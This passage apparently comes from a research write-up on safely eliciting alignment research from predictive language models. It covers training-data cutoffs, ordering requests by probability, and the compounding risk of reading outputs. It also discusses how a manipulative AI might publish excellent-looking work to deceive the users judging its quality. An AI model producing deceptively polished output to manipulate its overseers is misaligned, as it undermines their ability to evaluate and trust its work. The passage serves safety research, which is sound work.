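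This research mostly treats the time gap between a model's training data and its use as a defect. Here the gap makes the method safer, so a developer would have to give up ability on purpose. The experiments so far show that models with a cutoff can work, but not how much research ability a large model would lose if its training data ended five or ten years ago.

### Asking for less

A user can also avoid needless risk by asking for no more than the model can do. To find that limit, Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing requests from most to least probable, measuring how output quality changes down the list, and stopping when it no longer improves. Starting with a full solution to alignment and weakening the request until the quality drops could find the same limit, but the user would be making the most dangerous request first.

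Even in the safer order, the user has to make one request too many to find out where to stop. Suppose the baseline is 1% and the list has four requests, with natural chances of 50%, 20%, 5% and 1%. Their risks are 2%, 5%, 17% and 50%. If the third request gets the model's best work, the user learns this only by making the fourth and seeing no improvement. If the risks are independent, reading the first three outputs carries a total risk of about 22%, and reading the fourth raises it to 61%. Smaller steps near the end of the list would help. Better still, the user could measure the model's ability on problems with known answers that software can check, so that nobody has to read the outputs.

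Judging quality is another weak point. A manipulative AI would probably publish work that looks excellent, so the apparent quality might jump at the point where the predictor switches from predicting human authors to predicting an AI. A sudden large improvement after a small change in the request should therefore be a reason to stop, though a user who followed the rule literally would continue.

The same procedure works for dates. A user could ask for the forum's posts from three months ahead, then six, then twelve, and stop when the research no longer improves. The results of van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a date in the prompt changes little beyond the year a model states. If so, research from current models might not improve even at the first step.
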